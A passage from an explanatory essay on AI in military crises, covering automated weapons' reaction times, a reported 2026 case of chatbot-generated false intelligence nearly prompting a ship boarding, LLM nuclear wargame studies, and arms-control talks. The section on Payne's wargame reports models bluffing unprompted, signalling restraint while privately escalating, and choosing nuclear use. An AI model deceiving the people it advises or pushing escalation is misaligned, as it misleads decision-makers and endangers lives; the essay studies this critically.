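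| Attack with a short-range hypersonic missile | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 67% |
| Jamming a radar | 1 second | 10 minutes | 2 seconds | More than 99% |

A long drone flight gives the other side time to ask what is going on and may give the attacker time to recall the drone. People still steer most drones in the war in Ukraine remotely, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), so that war offers little evidence about what two automated fleets would do to each other.

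But flight time depends on where the weapons start. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 120 kilometres in 40 minutes. If it is already circling 2 kilometres from its target, it needs only 40 seconds. Palmer Luckey's plan to station drones near Taiwan would therefore leave less time to correct a mistake.

Missile defence requires fast decisions. A ship's radar can't see over the horizon, so it may not detect a low-flying missile until the missile is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second, in 30. Tank crews have even less time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second hits in half a second, so any system that shoots it down has to fire without waiting for human approval.

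In electronic warfare, a radar can change frequency many times a second, so a jammer that relied on a person to respond would always be too late. Cyber operations can be almost as fast. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by a malicious program called Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the program infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders in both fields have to let systems respond without human involvement, even though this raises the risk of escalation.

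A fast attack doesn't have to bring a fast reply, though. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread around the world within hours, causing billions of dollars of damage. The United States took eight months to blame Russia publicly, and then imposed sanctions. American officials had plenty of time to think because no automatic system had the authority to retaliate.

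A fast exchange is more dangerous when it affects a slower one. Klare warns that a cyberattack could cut nuclear commanders off from information during a crisis. The attack might be over in seconds, but the commanders would have to decide what to do without knowing whether missiles were on their way.

Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict and that militaries want control over their most destructive weapons. This makes automatic nuclear retaliation unlikely, at least in countries that trust their forces to survive a first strike. The argument is less reassuring about jammers and small patrol craft, which a navy may automate because it considers them minor.

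### Brakes on automatic responses

The simplest way to slow the exchange is to require a delay. If the two ships in the strait had to pause for 60 seconds after every five responses, they would exchange 25 responses in five minutes instead of 150, and officers would have four full minutes without a new response. If each side acts only in response to the other, a pause by one stops both. But if the other side's software exploits every pause, as Laird fears, the side that pauses may lose its ships. A navy is therefore more likely to accept delays on its attacks than on its defences.

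A government can also let its weapons return fire but never shoot first. Players have this option in the wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which an AI weapon set to fire automatically misfires during a fictional crisis between the United States and China. If both sides followed the rule perfectly, neither could start a battle, but sensors make mistakes. If each of 500 weapons wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours, the fleet will have a false alarm about every 20 hours. After the first shot, two sides that always return fire could keep shooting until they ran out of ammunition. The rule works better with a limit, such as allowing one shot in reply and requiring an order for any more.

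Geographic limits can keep a clash from spreading. A navy could program its drones to attack only inside a marked area of sea, so that a fight there couldn't reach ports or cities on the mainland. Keeping the two sides apart also gives people more time to react. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 250 metres a second each will close a 10-kilometre gap in 20 seconds and a 50-kilometre gap in 100. But a boundary can also trigger a fight. In the automated blockade that Sacks imagined, a captain who misjudged the distance to the line could start the battle.

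Rivals could agree on safe distances, perhaps as part of a wider agreement on incidents, but one side can also start keeping them on its own. Breaking Defense reported that after a tabletop game on encounters between uncrewed craft, experts wanted Washington to take the lead on safety rules even if Beijing didn't agree to them.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the stock market's trading halts. When fighting passed a set level of intensity, software would automatically restrict what AI systems could do. Unlike an exchange, an army can stop only its own side. An enemy that learned the threshold could send a few cheap drones to trigger the restriction and then begin its real attack. Halts have also caused trouble in markets. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds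 were worth.

Militaries could avoid some of these problems by automating interception but not retaliation. A ship could shoot down an incoming missile automatically but need an officer's order to fire at whoever launched it. The ship could still defend itself in time, and its officers would have time to find out whether the launch was a mistake. This wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

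## AI advice and false intelligence in a crisis

An officer with time to think can still act on a false report. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. They believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but that claim came from a chatbot and was wrong. People made every decision. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

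### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

The analyst behind the report worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs American special forces in Asia and the Pacific. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of what happened:

1. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest.
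2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the mistake and called the boarding off.

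The analyst had the first chance to catch the error. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from its training data, and a false sentence can sound as confident as a true one. Cargo is also easy to misjudge, because the same vacuum pump can be used in a dairy or a uranium enrichment plant. Chatbots are trained on a great deal of text about nuclear smuggling, which may have made a sinister explanation more likely when the question was about a ship near Iran in wartime, though this is only a guess. The analyst could have asked for the exact line in the manifest or intercept that supported the conclusion, then checked it in the original document. Automation bias may help explain why this didn't happen.

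The second use of AI only changed the report's format, but it probably did as much damage as the first. American intelligence standards require analysts to describe their sources, explain how sure they are and separate facts from assumptions, so readers take a properly formatted report as a sign that somebody has done this work. An analyst who has to write the paragraph on sources may also notice that there is no good source. When software writes that paragraph, the report looks the same and the analyst can miss the problem.

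Readers further up the chain didn't catch the mistake either. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The readers apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A one-line label would have given them a specific reason to check that part.

The last check worked, but very late. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report. In CNN's account, other officials discovered this. The difference matters because the analyst had already missed the error twice.

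Almost everything known about the episode comes from people CNN did not name. A long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many of them support each claim:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
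| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

The outline of the account is fairly solid, since four people described the plan to intercept. But outsiders can't easily judge how false the report was without knowing what was in the hold. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific gave CNN no comment.

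Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the strike on the school in Minab. They wrote of a "potential" AI hallucination, a statement made up by a model. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. They also want to know whether there have been other serious cases. There may have been, since CNN's sources described similar earlier errors, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

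### Did it almost start a war?

The phrase "almost started a war" came from a single source, but some outlets repeated it as fact. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) opens by saying that the chatbot's guess nearly drew the United States into a shooting war with China. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is more careful. Its headline mentions only the boarding, and the article attributes the line about war to CNN's source. The Maritime Executive, a shipping magazine, said a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Because officials caught the error in time, it called the result a misuse of resources.

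For a boarding to lead to war, somebody would probably have had to die, China would have had to respond with force instead of a protest, and the United States would have had to hit back. If each step had a one in five chance of following from the one before, the chance of war would be 1 in 125. Those odds are invented, and the real ones could be much lower, but 1 in 125 would be a terrible risk to take over a cargo that nobody had checked.

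China and the United States have been through several crises without fighting. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and its databases didn't show where the embassy was. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and the Chinese pilot died.

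Stopping ships had also become routine by 2026. American forces had intercepted several commercial vessels in the Indian Ocean in the months before June (Reuters, *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean, Pentagon says*, 2026). By late November they had disabled at least 15 merchant ships that tried to breach the blockade of Iran (Associated Press, *US military says it has disabled another ship*, 2026). One of these attacks killed three Indian sailors on a Palau-registered tanker (Toropin, *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire*, 2026). The deaths did not lead to war with India, which also has nuclear weapons.

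None of these cases is an exact match. The *Yinhe* crisis happened in peacetime, when China's navy was far weaker. In 2026 Chinese warships regularly patrolled the Gulf of Aden, and an armed escort might have reached the scene. Still, the evidence supports a narrower claim than "mutually automated destruction." The United States came close to boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds, which would have been humiliating and might have cost lives.

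But false intelligence has contributed to real wars. In August 1964 American analysts misread intercepted messages and reported that North Vietnam had attacked two destroyers, but the attack never happened. Congress authorised the use of force three days later, and the United States sent more than half a million troops to Vietnam over the following years. The report made it easier for President Johnson to escalate, though he may well have done so anyway.

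### Why a second source may not help

Intelligence officers guard against errors by looking for a second source. AI can weaken this check without anyone noticing. If two analysts in different offices ask the same chatbot about the same ship's manifest, both may wrongly conclude that the ship is carrying nuclear parts. A commander would then have two reports that seem to confirm each other but contain the same mistake.

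Nuclear warning depends heavily on independent sources. American officers use two kinds of sensor to look for signs of an attack: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Suppose each raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same night about once in a million nights, or once every 2,700 years. But if one faulty program interprets the data from both, they could be wrong together once every 1,000 nights, or a little under three years.

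This protection worked on 9 November 1979. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live system, so it looked just as a real attack was expected to look. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that their sensors had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. The Chinese ship's case was similar in that a false claim reached decision-makers in a familiar official format, and somebody exposed it by checking the underlying information.

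There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide whether missiles are on the way. A model is more likely to be used earlier, for example to summarise reports of troop movements and judge whether a rival is preparing for war. A president who had read a summary saying that war was likely might find a later false radar alarm more convincing. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but a state can keep that promise and still let software influence what those humans believe.

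American officers also can't check the AI that their opponents use. Schuler mentions that Anthropic had recently stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to build a program that tracked American naval positions from public data. If such a program mistook a supply run for the start of an attack, Iran might fire in response. The United States couldn't correct the error because it wouldn't have seen the program's report, and it might not learn why Iran had fired.

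### Payne's nuclear crisis game

The analyst's chatbot got a fact wrong, but a model with the right facts could still give dangerous advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

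On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match, so it could announce restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from total surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. The options had descriptions but no numbers, so the models had to work out which were more extreme.

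Payne also added accidents to the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Accidents could have lasting effects because each model's memory of earlier turns faded except when a rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions. An accident could look exactly like a deliberate breach of this kind, so it might count against the side that had it for the rest of the game. This is a good way to study accidental escalation, though real leaders can call each other to explain.

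The models bluffed without being told to. One wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in, and when both sides' threats were believable, the conflict sped up. This is a problem for deterrence, which depends on believable threats. No model ever made concessions or withdrew. At most, a model under pressure reduced the level of violence.

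Results changed when the games had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 went from no wins in four games to six in eight. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A tester who tried only the open-ended version would have thought it was safe. There were few games, though, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines.

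### What the 95 percent figure means

News reports about the study often repeated that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Readers could take this to mean that AI nearly always starts a nuclear war. But "going nuclear" can mean three very different things:

- threatening to use nuclear weapons
- using one or a few of them, for example against troops on a battlefield
- launching an all-out attack on the other country

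The 95 percent figure usually refers to limited use, with at least one battlefield nuclear weapon used in 20 of the 21 games. It can't refer to all-out attacks, because Payne writes in the abstract that strategic nuclear attack was "rare", though it did occur. Payne gives no percentage there but writes that the nuclear taboo, leaders' strong reluctance since 1945 to use these weapons, was no barrier to escalation.

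The figure is also a share of games, not of decisions, so a model could reach 95 percent without favouring nuclear weapons on most turns. An average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 95 percent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. One strike makes another more likely, however, so the true share of nuclear choices could be higher than 9 percent.

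Some uses may also have been accidents, because a model that chose a conventional attack could end up with something worse. Counting those accidents makes sense for judging how dangerous the whole situation is, but less sense for measuring what the models chose to do.

The setup also gave the models reasons to be aggressive. All 21 games produced a winner, and 18 ended in a knockout. Payne's instructions described one of the two countries' leaders as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios threatened the survival of the regime. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win and escalated might have been playing its role well.

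### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

A larger study from August 2026 asked many short questions instead. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for CSIS and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons and whether to stop another country from building them.

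The researchers created 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in each scenario and sometimes adding sentences to raise the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

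The models chose one of the two nuclear options, a threat or actual use, in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Both the lowest rate (ERNIE) and the highest (GLM) came from Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. GLM threatened nuclear force 22 percent of the time, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. Google's Gemini had the highest rate of use, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all, at 58 percent.

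Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a sensible judgment about a weak state with few other weapons, or a stereotype. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show which. An American officer is more likely to ask a model to predict what North Korea will do than to advise its leader. If the model exaggerated, the officer could expect a nuclear attack that North Korea wasn't planning.

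The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation cases, and at least four agreed in 67 percent. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows answers to vary, but good advice about nuclear war should not depend on either.

Those two percentages show that the models are steady on some questions and close to guessing on others. If a model gave its usual answer 84.5 percent of the time on every question, all five runs would agree in about 43 percent of cases, as they did. But at least four would agree in about 83 percent, well above the actual 67 percent. A user who asks a question only once can't tell which kind it is, because either way the model gives one fluent answer with a short rationale.

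Outright refusals were rare. Even GLM, which had the most refusals and unusable answers, declined for safety or ethical reasons only five times out of more than 47,000. Developers can't rely on a model to refuse when it shouldn't advise on nuclear weapons, at least when the question looks like a policy exercise.

### Why the two rates can't be compared

It is tempting to conclude that the models became less dangerous between February and August, as the figure fell from 95 percent to between 8 and 23. But the two studies measured different things:

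| | Payne's simulation | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What each percentage counts | Games with many choices | Single answers |
| What counts as nuclear | Use of a weapon, in the 95 percent figure | A threat or use |
| Options | 30 | 5 |
| Countries | Two invented superpowers | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
| Opponent | Another model that could escalate | None that responded |
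| Random accidents | Yes | No |

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a change of model can't fully explain their different results. Small chances also add up over a long game, especially against a rival that escalates. The benchmark's low rate of actual use is reassuring about a single question, but offers little reassurance about a week-long crisis in which officers consult a model every hour.

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models play invented countries in wargames. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how models and national security experts played the US-China wargame with the misfiring AI weapon. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario.

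Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, including Payne's, so the results can't show how the best models of December 2026 would behave. Gemini 3 Flash wasn't even Google's most capable model when Payne used it. Payne noticed strong similarities to the styles of play in an earlier study of older models, so some habits seem to persist across generations. But the tests are better as a warning about what to check in current systems than as a description of them.

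### Are games a poor guide, and are people worse?

Critics can fairly object that nobody uses a chatbot this way. Instead of picking one of five letters, a real adviser can ask for more information, suggest a phone call or propose something nobody had listed. Jensen and colleagues agree that their format is "not meant to reproduce how LLMs are or should be used". They used fixed options so that they could change one detail at a time and measure the effect. Models may also detect that a scenario is an exercise and respond as a character in a thriller would.

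The ship incident strengthens the objection in one respect, because a model could choose restraint in every benchmark scenario and still misidentify a ship's cargo. The chatbot made that mistake, but as far as anyone has reported, it didn't recommend a boarding, and people decided how to respond. A more relevant test would give analysts realistic files on 100 ships, a few containing misleading details, and measure how many false reports get through with and without a chatbot. It could also test whether labelling AI-written passages helps.

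But researchers can run a game five times to see whether the advice changes, which nobody can do with a real nuclear crisis. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is a problem for any use of these models, even if the questions were artificial, because advice that changes for no reason is unreliable.

Another objection is that human leaders are the greater danger. They have started every war, and they don't need AI to believe false intelligence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that didn't exist, and a defector had made up some of the evidence. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported a survey in which nearly 60 percent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions as the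 models, so their results can't show that models are more aggressive than human leaders.

This objection is right about history, and AI might even help in a crisis. A program that checked every claim in a report against the original documents could have caught the error about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off. A model might also show an angry leader options that the generals hadn't mentioned.

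Still, the dangers from leaders and AI are connected, because a leader who wants a particular answer can keep asking. Suppose a model recommends an attack 15 percent of the time. An official who asks once will probably get a milder answer, but one who asks five times has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to attack, and ten attempts raise the chance to 80 percent. The official can then put that answer in a memo and leave out the rest. Before the invasion of Iraq, officials who wanted more support for their case had to find another source or pressure an analyst, who might object or talk to a journalist. A chatbot makes such support much easier to get. Keeping every question and answer on file with the report would make selective use of the answers harder to hide, and would also have let the officers planning the boarding see where the claim about the cargo came from.

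## Nuclear arms agreements and attempts to limit AI weapons

The United States proposed the first limits on nuclear weapons ten months after Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that an international authority should control every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority's inspectors would be allowed to go anywhere, and no country could use a Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

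Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, destroying the existing bombs before setting up controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors through Soviet factories, where they would probably have found the secret Soviet bomb project, while America still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required America to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The commission backed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it with its veto in the Security Council.

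### The first limits

A 1959 treaty banned nuclear tests in Antarctica, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little else until after October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during that crisis, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

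The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check for them. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect at least seven suspicious sites a year. Khrushchev would allow two or three. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests underground, after they had signed the treaty.

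| Agreement | What the parties accepted | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow | Nothing to check |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No tests except underground | Air samples, satellites and other sensors outside the rival's borders |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear-armed states among its members | International inspectors who account for uranium and plutonium |
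| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on the number of missile launchers | Satellite photographs |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Inspectors at the other side's bases |
| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

The superpowers made the easiest agreements first, and didn't let inspectors into each other's missile bases until four decades after Baruch had called for inspectors everywhere. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, though much of that decline was due to the end of the Cold War. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

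### What inspectors could count

Nuclear weapons are unusually easy to track because they need rare material. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a bomb. Producing that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and a large enrichment plant. Inspectors can weigh what goes into the plant, measure what comes out, and ask about any difference.

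Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. Seismic stations around the world picked up North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although it was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Missile silos take months to dig, so satellites can photograph them. The 1972 agreements forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing its own launchers.

Negotiators counted launchers mainly because launchers were visible. They couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I didn't limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on one missile, and the number of warheads rose by thousands over the following decade while launchers stayed within the agreed limits. A treaty on AI weapons that counted drones could fail in the same way, because each side would keep to its number of drones and improve the software.

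### Checking a software setting

If a treaty banned a drone part, such as an extra fuel tank, and 50 of the 500 drones at a base contained it, inspectors who opened 20 at random would find at least one violation about 88 percent of the time. If the treaty instead required a person to approve every attack, the violation might be a line in a settings file that tells the drone not to wait for approval. Soldiers could remove the line before the inspectors arrived and restore it after they left, so even inspecting all 500 drones would find nothing.

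Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. This would show that a drone was running the approved version on the day of the visit, but not what it would run in a war. Inspectors would also have to read the software before approving it, which might reveal to a state's enemies how to fool its drones.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested a way round this in 2013. The weapon would record what the operator saw and approved in each attack. The state would keep the recording secret but immediately send a digital fingerprint of it to an international body. If another country later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the state could produce the recording, and investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since. They could then check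 what happened in a particular attack without seeing the weapon's software. But a state could stage a recording in advance, and few armies would hand over footage of a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

Some researchers hope that monitoring advanced chips could help limit AI, as monitoring uranium helps limit nuclear weapons. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed monitoring the specialised chips used to train very large AI models to check compliance with limits on that training. This might work for models that need tens of thousands of such chips, but a commercial computer module costing a few hundred dollars is enough for a small attack drone to recognise a vehicle.

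A treaty can work without inspections if the weapon isn't very useful. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 with no means of checking compliance, and armies have shown little interest in them since. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme for almost two decades after signing it. Autonomous weapons look more like the second case, because armies have a strong reason to want weapons that still work when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

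### Promises about nuclear decisions

Governments have gone furthest in promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control, agree on any way to check it, or make the promise legally binding. They said nothing specific about software that interprets a missile warning or summarises intelligence for the president. They also did not restrict AI that helps conventional forces find nuclear missiles, which is what Chinese military researchers fear most.

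The Biden administration had already made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it said that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" should cover some of the warning and intelligence systems that the Lima statement leaves out. Britain and France made a similar commitment jointly with the United States that year.

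The Times reporters' April statement that Russia had made no such commitment now looks too strong. Later sources count Russia among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. Russia took no part in the Lima statement, but its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. All nine may never commit, because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, which makes it difficult for it to promise human control over them.

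The seven promises don't amount to one agreement. Even Dead Hand, the Soviet retaliation system, might satisfy the weakest of them, since an officer in a bunker would carry out the final launch. The promises are still worth having, because a general who proposed automatic launch would have to explain why the president should break one. Governments also give up little by making them, since leaders don't want to lose control of nuclear weapons anyway.

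On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They declared again that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in the Korea Times, adds that they announced no plans for arms control talks. China has long refused three-way talks on cutting warheads, because it has far fewer than the United States or Russia. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

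The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed history. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985, and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails on AI, which does not commit either of them to a specific measure. American diplomats told a conference in Geneva the same week that the two presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. This would go beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Americans remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

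### Five days in Geneva

That conference was the five-yearly review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in five protocols on subjects such as landmines and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted to add a sixth. Some observers compared the effort to the nuclear treaties of the 1960s, according to *Killerroboter* (2026), a report from inside the conference by the Swiss weekly WOZ. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

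States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. In 2023 they told an expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the group's draft was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its Dutch chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened the report.

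Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to lead the conference's discussions on autonomous weapons, then proposed that states finish a draft protocol in 30 days of negotiations, 15 in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish it in 25 days, all in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

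He also reports that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October to call for the CCW to begin negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. But the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty, so the vote overstates support for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a better measure. Even that count may be slightly too high, because Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

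The United States argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It favoured voluntary guidelines and proposed five years of talks to write them, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also considered existing law sufficient but fought mostly over procedure. On the first day it demanded a rule change to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, and the discussions on autonomous weapons moved behind closed doors. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept.

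The other military powers were divided. Britain, France and Germany wanted to start negotiating and decide later whether the result would be binding. China said it was willing to negotiate a protocol, but it may have had little to give up, because hardly any weapon that armies now use would fit its description of the weapons it had in mind. Its 2018 paper listed five characteristics of them, including that nobody could stop them once launched and that they could learn to exceed people's expectations.

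Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last two nights:

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | To negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
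| Friday night | To negotiate a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Member states will then decide, again by consensus.

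### A step forward or two lost years?

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward. Its foreign ministry argued that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions and that the consensus rule had made a binding mandate impossible for now, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). It conceded that the main work was still to come. Reto Wollenmann, the ministry's senior adviser on AI and security, told WOZ that few other talks on the laws of war still include the United States, China and Russia.

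Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against AI weapons, called the mandate "an empty agreement". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator in a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press that the outcome was a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

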